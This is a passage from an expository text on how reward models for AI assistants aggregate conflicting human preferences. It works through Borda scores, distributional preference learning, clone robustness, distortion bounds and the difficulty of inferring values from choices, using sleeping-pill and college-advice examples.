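In one of the paper's simulations, each option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth that number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more is worth double its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still the number itself. Option 0.9 is worth more on average than option 0.7. But half the people rank option 0.9 near the bottom, so its Borda score is only about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for option 0.7. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, so the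 safe option, 0.7, scored higher than the divisive one, 0.9.

The Borda rule undervalues strong feelings because a member adds to an option's score according to the share of the other options she ranks below it. Once she ranks an option first, she can't add any more, however much she cares. Members can also gain by misreporting their preferences. The sixty who prefer A could give it the highest score by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

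Members with different feelings could cast the same votes on the sleeping-pill replies. Suppose the sixty value replies A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, while the forty value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are then 6.0 for A, 3.8 for B and 0.4 for C, so A is best for the group. A majority prefers the reply with the higher average in every pair, yet the Borda rule chooses B. Now suppose the sixty value the replies at 2, 1 and 0 and the forty at 0, 10 and 5. The averages become 1.2, 4.6 and 2.0, so B is best. Every member would cast the same votes in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities.

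They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because a group's most extreme members might then shape it. They propose starting by finding out where people disagree.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, as Siththaranjan and his co-authors call their method, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model produces a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

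Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If people are divided over an answer, a wide spread matches their choices better than a narrow one. More data won't make the spread shrink, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

The researchers tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The table shows how often the standard models, and the version with a fixed list of scores,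 preferred the harmful answer. The last column shows how often their preferences matched human raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary requests.

| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
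| Both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Here, the bottom of an answer's range is a score low enough that the model estimates only a 1% chance the answer deserves less. Scoring answers this way cut the preference for harmful answers by about half compared with a single score, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The version with a mean and a spread reduced the preference for harmful answers less, to 20.3%.

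The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since the average did worse than an ordinary score. Using the bottom is itself an aggregation rule, and it gives whoever would rate an answer lowest something close to a veto. That makes sense when the low ratings come from people judging harm. On the sleeping-pill replies, the rule would probably count against reply A because forty members rank it last, even if the other sixty badly need the information.

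The method is more convincing as a way to detect mixed standards. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the answers, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the version with a mean and a spread, the share was 0.89 when they trained it on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on both together. A company could treat a low share as a warning and read the answers with the widest spreads. In the college example, this might reveal that customers disagree about the grant, but it would not show that the minority has far more at stake, because the method still learns only from comparisons.

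### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score is an average over the other options, so it depends on which options the company includes. If the company had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40 and the fit would have put A first. Adding C puts B ahead, although nobody ranks C first and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's conditions rule out this kind of reversal.

Language models make this problem worse because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the scores of all the others, even when the data show exactly what share of people prefer each answer.

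They demonstrate this with the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also played the part of raters with different tastes. Of these simulated raters, 40% preferred romance to art and art to food, 30% preferred food to romance and romance to art, and 30% preferred art to food and food to romance. In a second dataset, the researchers added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are much the same as descriptions about food. If every rater treats restaurants and food alike, their tastes imply these Borda scores:

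| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Art | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Food | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Art gains from the extra topic because 70% of the raters prefer art to food, so there are now two topics that most raters rank below art. Romance loses because 60% of them prefer food to romance. The neural networks that Procaccia and colleagues trained on 1,000 comparisons from each dataset matched this calculation. Romance had the highest average score in the original data, and art had the highest once restaurants were included.

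To fix this, they give less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of an answer weighted 0.375 gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42, while the other weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. They then multiply the training penalty for each comparison by the weights of both answers. With this change, the scores in the Paris experiment stayed roughly the same when restaurants were added.

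Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is stable if people's opinions change only gradually as an answer moves through the space. This assumption is doubtful for medical advice. A draft that says to take 5 milligrams and one that says to take 50 may have almost identical embeddings, but a pharmacist would rate them very differently. The weights also depend on which embedding the company uses and which region it treats as the space of possible answers. The researchers built the Paris experiment to show that duplicates can cause problems, and they say it doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

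### When everyone prefers the losing answer

If every member prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply has the higher Borda score, because each member also ranks it above every reply she ranks below the other. The ideal Bradley–Terry fit therefore respects unanimous preferences. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the text, and adjusting its parameters to fit one pair also changes its scores for other pairs.

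*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that fitting one score to a whole group can reverse a unanimous preference. The result covers models whose score is a weighted sum of features, and it holds for a broad class of training penalties, including the Bradley–Terry one. The paper also shows that any rule that produces such a score from majority preferences alone must sometimes fail in the same way.

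Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simple example of the cause, with one person and three answers. Applied to the sleeping-pill drafts, the two features could be how detailed a draft is and how cautious it is. The member values caution twice as much as detail:

| Draft | Detail | Caution | Value to the member | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
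| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly more cautious | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted scores assume a limit on the overall size of the two weights. The detailed draft has much more detail than the other two, so the model lowers its penalty most by putting nearly all its weight on detail. It then ranks the slightly more cautious draft below the plain one, although the only person involved prefers the cautious one.

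Disagreement among several people limits the weights even when there is no explicit limit. If members split over detailed drafts, a model that predicts their choices very confidently incurs a large penalty whenever someone chooses the other way. This keeps the weights small, so a preference that everyone shares can be outweighed if it concerns a small difference between drafts.

A more flexible model doesn't entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the score can still go against a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a simple neural network of any fixed width with certain limits on its parameters. They place the answers specially for each kind of model, and their counterexamples need more answers when the model is more flexible. The proofs show that the failure is possible but don't measure how common it is.

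Large panels are rarely unanimous, so the result may matter more when developers train on a short list of written principles, each of which Hollender and Kraiczy treat as a voter. An answer could then score higher than another even though it is less helpful and more toxic.

They also look for a fix that changes the data but keeps the usual training method. For scores that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the fitted ranking always follows unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally, all have the same length and come from at least two voters with different priorities. A company could make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences between answers, but collecting comparisons in every direction would be much harder. Even under these conditions, the fitted ranking can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. *Axioms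 for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* offers a different rule that follows both unanimous preferences and consistent majority preferences, but it doesn't work by minimising a training penalty, so developers would have to change how they fit the model.

### Richer features and cycles

Most of the simulated raters in the Paris experiment prefer romance to art, most prefer art to food, and most prefer food to romance. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no single score can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how cycles interact with the features that a reward model uses.

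They start with the excess loss, which is the difference between a model's average penalty and the lowest penalty anyone could achieve by knowing the exact share of members on each side of every pair. They prove that it always splits into two parts:

excess loss = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q)

Here p is the actual share of members who prefer one answer to another, and q is the share the model predicts. p̃ is the average of p over pairs of answers that the features can't distinguish. D(p, q) is the extra penalty for predicting q when the truth is p. The average of D(p, p̃) is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same. The average of D(p̃, q) is the agreement cost, which comes from fitting a single score to what the features do distinguish.

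Their example has three answers with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of members prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. A model that uses only the first feature must score answers 1 and 3 equally, so it predicts an even split between them, although only a third of members prefer answer 1.

A model that uses both features can tell all three apart. To match the members' choices, answer 1 would need a score 0.69 higher than answer 2, which would need a score 0.69 higher than answer 3, which would need a score 0.69 higher than answer 1. But the differences around any loop must add up to zero:

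(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

The best this model can do is to give all three answers the same score and predict an even split every time. For pairs of different answers, the average losses are:

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature removes the confusion between answers, but the predictions don't improve at all.

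Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on synthetic data and on three real datasets: people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgments of chatbot conversations. As they used more embedding dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement loss rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take as evidence that richer features can make a reward model worse.

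However, if the score can be any function of the features, adding a feature can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model could ignore it. So the higher totals that Dong and colleagues found with more dimensions must come from how they fitted the scores, and may mean that training stopped before reaching the best ones. Their decomposition is still useful to a company whose model predicts poorly. If most of the excess loss is embedding loss, better features could help. If most of it is agreement cost even at the best fit, a single score can't represent the members' combined choices, and the company would need something else.

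### Counting correct choices

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a fix for a different problem: the standard fit gives too little weight to people who feel strongly. In their example, most users would gain slightly from an option and a minority would lose a great deal. If 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the average effect is a loss of 2.3. Each user chooses with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula. Those who gain choose the option 73% of the time and those who lose almost never do. About 51% of all choices therefore favour the option, so the standard fit gives it a positive score. Raising the minority's loss from 10 to 1,000 would barely change the data, because they already reject the option nearly every time.

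Aouad and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features and the data are idealised in certain ways, the standard fit amounts to a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight depends on how variable their choices are. Someone who hesitates between answers counts for more than someone who is sure, and a person with extremely strong preferences counts for almost nothing.

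The sign estimator instead minimises the number of recorded choices that the scores put in the wrong order, regardless of how large the gaps between scores are. It would rank the sleeping-pill replies A, B, C, because that order agrees with 73% of choices, while the standard fit's order agrees with only 67%. Much like training on majority labels, it follows the majority on each pair wherever one set of scores can do so, but the company needs only one person's choice for each comparison.

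The majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues prove that under this assumption the sign estimator recovers the order of the average utilities, and that the standard fit can still get the order wrong. Finding the best scores exactly is computationally hard, so in practice they use a smooth approximation.

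The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a set of preferences to each person and treated the average as the truth. The standard fit disagreed with that average on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The angle between the estimated preferences and the average was 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a separate score to each, even though that method uses information about who made each choice.

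The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to work even when the assumption is only approximately true. But the disagreements were small. On a typical pair of answers, two people's chances of choosing the same answer over the other differed by about 10 percentage points. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, but this doesn't test what happens when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

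The sign estimator fails in that case. In the example where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, 51% of choices favour the harmful option, so the estimator recommends it too. It would also leave out the Pell Grant information, because most of the customers would rather not see it.

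## Inferring values from choices

Suppose the company knew exactly how each of its 100 members would choose between any two replies about the sleeping pill. It would know that sixty members rank the replies A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. It still wouldn't know how much any of them cares, or which of their choices are mistakes.

### The same choices with different stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that members can feel very differently and still cast the same votes. The table puts two possible accounts of the feelings behind the sleeping-pill replies on a scale from 0 to 1, to show how much welfare the company could lose by choosing wrongly.

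| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: each of the sixty | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First account: each of the forty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **First account: average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.20** |
| Second account: each of the sixty | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second account: each of the forty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Second account: average** | **0.60** | **0.14** | **0.04** |

B is best for the group under the first account, where the sixty like it almost as much as A, but A is best under the second, where the sixty badly need the schedule of doses. Under the second account, a company that sent B would achieve less than a quarter of the possible welfare, even if its model predicted every choice correctly.

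People who choose with some randomness reveal more. A member who picks A on some days and B on others probably values them about equally, and if she made the same choice hundreds of times, the Bradley–Terry formula would show how far apart they are for her. But the company usually gets one choice from each member and pools them. If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with its advantage over B, pooling would do no harm. Each member's chance would be

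½ + k × (her utility for A − her utility for B)

and the share of members choosing A would be ½ plus k times the average difference, so the more popular reply would also have the higher welfare. No straight line can continue forever, because a probability can't exceed 1. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens instead: a difference of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of choosing the better option, and doubling the difference adds less than one percentage point. Halpern and colleagues explain that whenever the relation is not a straight line, two groups can split in exactly the same proportions and yet differ in average utility. This can happen with only two options and unlimited data.

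Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the same conclusion about any method that doesn't know who made each choice. They also looked for the problem in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda score favoured the third of the four answers, which was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The average of the estimated utilities favoured the fourth answer, "not at all likely". The researchers picked this question to illustrate the problem. To estimate the utilities, they had to assume a formula for how people choose, so the average isn't a direct measurement of what the respondents valued.

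### How much welfare a method can lose

A company that can't identify the best reply might still avoid a terrible one. Distortion measures how well a method does this. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the option the method picks. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible welfare, while a distortion of 5 means the best option could have given members five times as much welfare as the one picked.

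Suppose the company knows only the two rankings and assumes that each member's favourite reply is worth 1 to her. In the worst case for A, the sixty like B almost as much as A and the forty get nothing from A. B is then worth nearly 1 on average and A only 0.6, a ratio of 1.67. In the worst case for B, the sixty get nothing from B and the forty like A almost as much as B. A is then worth nearly 1 on average and B only 0.4, a ratio of 2.5. By this standard A is the safer choice. But the assumption excludes the second account in the table, where the forty's favourite is worth only 0.2 to them. Without the assumption, neither ratio has an upper limit, because the members who prefer the chosen reply might value it at almost nothing.

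Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of methods for training AI systems. They let members' utilities be anything from 0 to 1 and assume that each member follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between her own utilities multiplied by a number β. This number is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utilities. Each member makes one comparison, and the company can collect as many as it likes. Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

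(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in direct comparisons, achieves exactly this figure. For standard reward learning, which picks the option with the highest Borda score, they can guarantee only the square of it:

| β | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Proven limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|
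| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for standard reward learning may be below that limit, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a group like the following, with β set to 10. In this group, 4.8% of members value one particular answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The few who love the answer choose it nearly every time, and the many who slightly dislike it choose it a little less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the choices evenly. That one answer has five times the welfare of any other, but the data look the same as if nobody cared which answer the assistant gave, so a method can find it only by luck.

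The guarantee gets worse as β rises, so more consistent choices reveal less about welfare. How much members waver between two options shows how close the options are, but if members always pick their favourite, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. A company that discards inconsistent raters to clean up its data may therefore be discarding some evidence about how strongly people feel.

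The two methods differ more when the assistant has to stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require. In an example with β again at 10, an excellent answer is worth 1 to nearly everyone, a passable one is worth 0.1 to the same people, and a niche one is worth nothing to them. One member in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the other two answers at 0. On average, the passable answer is worth about 500 times as much as the niche one. Yet against the excellent answer, the niche one wins 2.45 comparisons in 10,000 and the passable one only 2.23, because the one member who values the niche answer always chooses it. If almost all the data are comparisons with the excellent answer, the reward model will score the niche answer above the passable one. An assistant that hardly ever writes the excellent answer, and can't move far from its starting point, will then learn to give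 the niche one.

Gölz and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. If the company pairs answers for comparison in certain ways, the distortion can be unlimited. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee, measured against the best the assistant could do without moving further from its starting point. The example is extreme because the excellent answer must appear in the data more than 20,000 times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the standard method can do when answers appear in the comparisons as often as the assistant would write them.

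### Guarantees for separate groups

A good average can hide a bad result for some members. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list that the company draws up in advance, even when the groups overlap. Their method uses one comparison per person and gives different mixtures of answers to people in different groups. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single mixture for that group, falls to the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is larger if the smallest group is rare.

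Distortion is much lower in groups whose members want the same thing. It approaches 1 when nearly everyone has the same favourite and the assistant is free to give it. Members may still differ in how strongly they feel, but this no longer affects which answer is best for the group.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, used them to simulate one choice per person, and checked the results against ratings withheld from the method. The six overlapping groups they studied included ones defined by age, coffee expertise and working from home. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised overall welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, the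 language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The distortion was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with Nash learning.

These losses are far smaller than the worst cases. When the researchers simulated coffee choices with β at 4, their method's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.09, while the theory guarantees only that it will not exceed about 2.07. Choosing among four coffees is an easy test, though, since nobody's health or education depends on the result. The method also needs to know which groups a user belongs to. In the college example, it could protect students who need the Pell Grant only if the company had listed low-income students as a group and knew which of its customers were in it.

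### Imitation and mistakes

Knowing how strongly members feel would not tell the company which of their choices are mistakes.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

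Christiano argues that a more accurate model of the panel's behaviour would always be better if the company only wanted an assistant that copied the panel. But the company may be inferring the members' goals so that the assistant can serve those goals better than the members could themselves. The assistant then has to know where to depart from what they would do. A perfectly accurate model of their behaviour can't help with this, because it leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Improving on the members' behaviour requires a model of which parts of it are errors, and Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair".

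Comparing predictive accuracy, the usual way to choose between models, doesn't work for error models. Suppose one model treats the panel's dislike of clumsy English as a prejudice, and another treats it as a sincere view about clarity. Both predict the same refusals, but they lead to different recommendations about which draft to use. Simple error models treat people as rational apart from random noise. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a "complicated mess" of interacting processes, and that describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour. He also allows that there may be no good answer to what a person without flaws would do.

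### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists often do with other data, is not enough to infer what she wants. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains it perfectly.

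Take a member who refuses every draft that gives doses to someone who hasn't seen a doctor. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep people safe | She picks what serves her aims |
| To put people in danger | She picks what defeats her aims |
| To refuse such drafts for their own sake | She picks what serves her aims |
| Nothing | She refuses such drafts whatever her aims are |

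The last row extends to any reward function: there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of wants. This is almost trivial, and one would expect a preference for simplicity to rule out the sillier explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second row of the table comes from the first by reversing two signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

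(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A program needs only a few extra instructions to reverse two signs, so "wants safety and pursues it" and "wants danger and bungles it" are about equally simple. The explanations in the last two rows are even simpler. Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last two contain almost nothing beyond that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

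These results hold for any programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify a great many biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their main argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a rule that can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite is already useless as a guide to what she wants.

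The inversion problem, in which the pantry couldn't distinguish an owner who regretted the crisps from one who didn't, is a mild case of the same difficulty. In that case, a survey question might have revealed whether the owner regretted them. But a survey answer is also behaviour, and Christiano's imaginary table already contains the person's answer to every possible question. A planner that always defeats its owner's aims would also misreport them.

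### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Nobody suspects the cautious member of wanting to poison people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. Their theorem is therefore an argument for stating such assumptions openly, and they hope that with a small number of them, people could learn the rest from data.

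In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell show that a few assumptions can be enough to infer someone's values from her choices. They study yes-or-no decisions where the decision-maker can't be sure of the correct answer, such as whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. If she wants to minimize the expected harm from her errors, she will treat the patient once the probability of a heart attack passes some threshold, and that threshold reveals how she weighs one kind of error against the other. Similarly, a panel member who refuses a draft whenever the chance that it is dangerous is at least 2% is treating a dangerous draft that gets through as 0.98/0.02, or 49, times as bad as a safe draft that she blocks. If every draft were obviously safe or obviously dangerous, any threshold would fit her rulings, so they wouldn't reveal how she weighs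 the two errors. Difficult cases are therefore more informative, and an observer needs fewer decisions if many of them fall near the threshold.

The method can also cope with some kinds of error. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover the trade-off when the decision-maker ignores part of the evidence, and under further conditions even when the observer doesn't know which part. But they assume that she prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which excludes a member who wants dangerous outcomes but fails to bring them about. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities. If a member overestimates danger by a factor of two, and refuses drafts when she believes the chance is 4%, she will rule like someone who estimates danger accurately and has a threshold of 2%. The observer would infer a ratio of 49 to 1 when hers is 24 to 1. Asking her to estimate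 the danger as well as to rule on the draft would expose this mistake.

Christiano accepts that inferring values from choices works in narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Checking doses for a pharmacist is more like driving, while deciding whether people should get medical information without seeing a doctor is more like designing a city, because the group's members disagree about what would count as an error.

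Assumptions about psychology are harder to agree on in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a company labels some of its members' choices as biased, it is partly applying its own culture's view of good reasoning. It should at least write that view down so members can object to it.

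### Models that outperform the judges they copy

Some of the oldest research on predicting people's judgments seems to contradict Christiano, because models trained only to imitate judges outperformed the judges. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict the clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. These formulas still agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did.

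Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, collected similar results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures below are average correlations with the correct answer, where 1 would be perfect:

| | Clinicians' diagnoses | Illinois students' predictions of grades |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Formulas fitted to the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Formulas with random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 |
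| Formulas with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The formulas did better than the judges because they were consistent. A tired or distracted clinician may judge two identical patients differently, but a formula always gives them the same score. The last two rows suggest that the judges' own weights contributed little, since random weights did about as well as weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better. The random weights had arbitrary sizes but the right direction, so a high score on a sign of psychosis always counted towards psychosis.

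These results are compatible with Christiano's argument, which is about perfectly accurate models. Goldberg's formulas were inaccurate, but this helped because they left out the clinicians' lapses. In effect, they contained a crude error model that treated anything a weighted sum couldn't capture as a mistake. That works when departures from the formula are mostly noise, but it would also discard a clinician's correct insight that two scores mean something different in combination.

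A formula keeps any bias that a judge applies regularly. Suppose a member's score for a draft is 2 × accuracy − 1 × clumsiness + 2 × noise, where the three quantities are unrelated and vary by the same amount, and the noise comes from tiredness and mood. A model that learned her weights perfectly would drop the noise:

| Correlation with | The member's scores | The model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.89 |
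| Clumsy English | −0.33 | −0.45 |

The model judges accuracy better than she does, but it also marks down clumsy English more consistently. Averaging over many members likewise keeps any prejudice they share. Goldberg and Dawes could tell that the formulas were an improvement because they had diagnoses and grades to check them against. No such record exists for what the panel ought to value, so the company can't tell whether the variation its model removes was random error or came from members' consciences.

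### Collecting slightly richer data

The company can easily collect some of the information it lacks. Suppose half of the panel's choices favour opening with a few words of sympathy. The members may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly want the sympathy and half strongly dislike it. With only one choice from each member, the company can't tell which is true. If it asks everyone again a few weeks later, indifferent members will repeat their first answer about half the time, while those with strong views will nearly always repeat it.

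*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much the company can learn from one or two comparisons per person. It assumes that a member's utility for a draft is a weighted sum of the draft's features, that every member's weights have the same overall magnitude, and that the company can find pairs of drafts that differ in any direction it chooses. Under these assumptions, the company can identify the draft with the highest average utility by asking enough members for one comparison each.

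This is consistent with the result that comparisons don't reveal welfare, because it assumes that everybody's weights are equally long. Suppose the company shows each member two drafts that differ in a random direction and records the direction of the one she prefers. On average, the recorded direction matches the direction of her weights, so averaging over everyone gives an estimate of the group's average weights. But each choice counts the same however strongly the member feels, so the estimate is right only if everybody's weights are equally long, meaning that nobody has more at stake overall than anybody else. The method would count a student who can't afford college without a grant the same as a student who is mildly bored by the subject.

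Two comparisons per member reveal much more. Ge and colleagues prove that they identify the whole distribution of members' weights, as does a single comparison in which members also say whether their preference is strong. The company could then pursue aims other than the highest average. For example, it could subtract a penalty for inequality:

average utility − α × standard deviation of utility

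Here α is the importance the company gives to equality. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the members and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average, but any α above zero favours the first. One comparison per member isn't enough to choose between them, because it doesn't show how spread out the members' utilities are.

Shirali and colleagues also use a second comparison, but without assuming that everyone's weights are equally long. With two choices from each person, they can partly correct a common training method that adjusts the assistant directly, without a reward model. A complete correction needs an answer from every type of user on each pair, and it can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no direct method can use the other pairs and still guarantee the right result. To use those pairs, a developer would have to train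 separate reward models for different people, which costs more.

Asking people to choose among three options can reveal patterns that don't show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose replies A, B and C each win half of their comparisons with each of the others. If members' feelings about the three are unrelated, each will be the favourite of about a third. If instead A and B are near-copies that appeal to the same people, C will be the favourite of half, and A and B will share the other half. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies this kind of data, and Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to choose the best of three gives essentially complete information about the distribution of preferences, if the paper's model of how people choose is right.

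The company could also time how long its members take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence for each option and decides when the balance of evidence reaches a boundary. The stronger her preference, the faster the balance moves. In a simple version of the model, someone with a strong preference might choose her favourite 99.8% of the time. Someone with a preference twice as strong would choose her favourite more than 99.9% of the time, which is too small a difference to notice, but she would decide in half the time. Response times are therefore most useful when preferences are so strong that choices reveal little about how strong they are.

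The paper proves that a company can use response times to recover a group's average preference, even when the members differ and the company can't identify them. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, although recording them would take little effort. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious about deciding. A member who reads slowly would seem to care less than she does, and one who clicks without reading would seem to care a lot. The experiments with rushed film choices also found that quick answers can be the most prejudiced, so a company that gave them extra weight might amplify reactions that its members would disown.

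### Learning how a policymaker weighs people

Even when every member's utilities are known, someone has to decide how to combine them. The company could try to learn how from a person whose decisions it admires. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether past decisions can reveal a policymaker's idea of fairness. They give the example of public health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic, when closing a school helped medically vulnerable people but harmed pupils and parents.

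They assume that the policymaker ranks policies by a power mean of people's utilities:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

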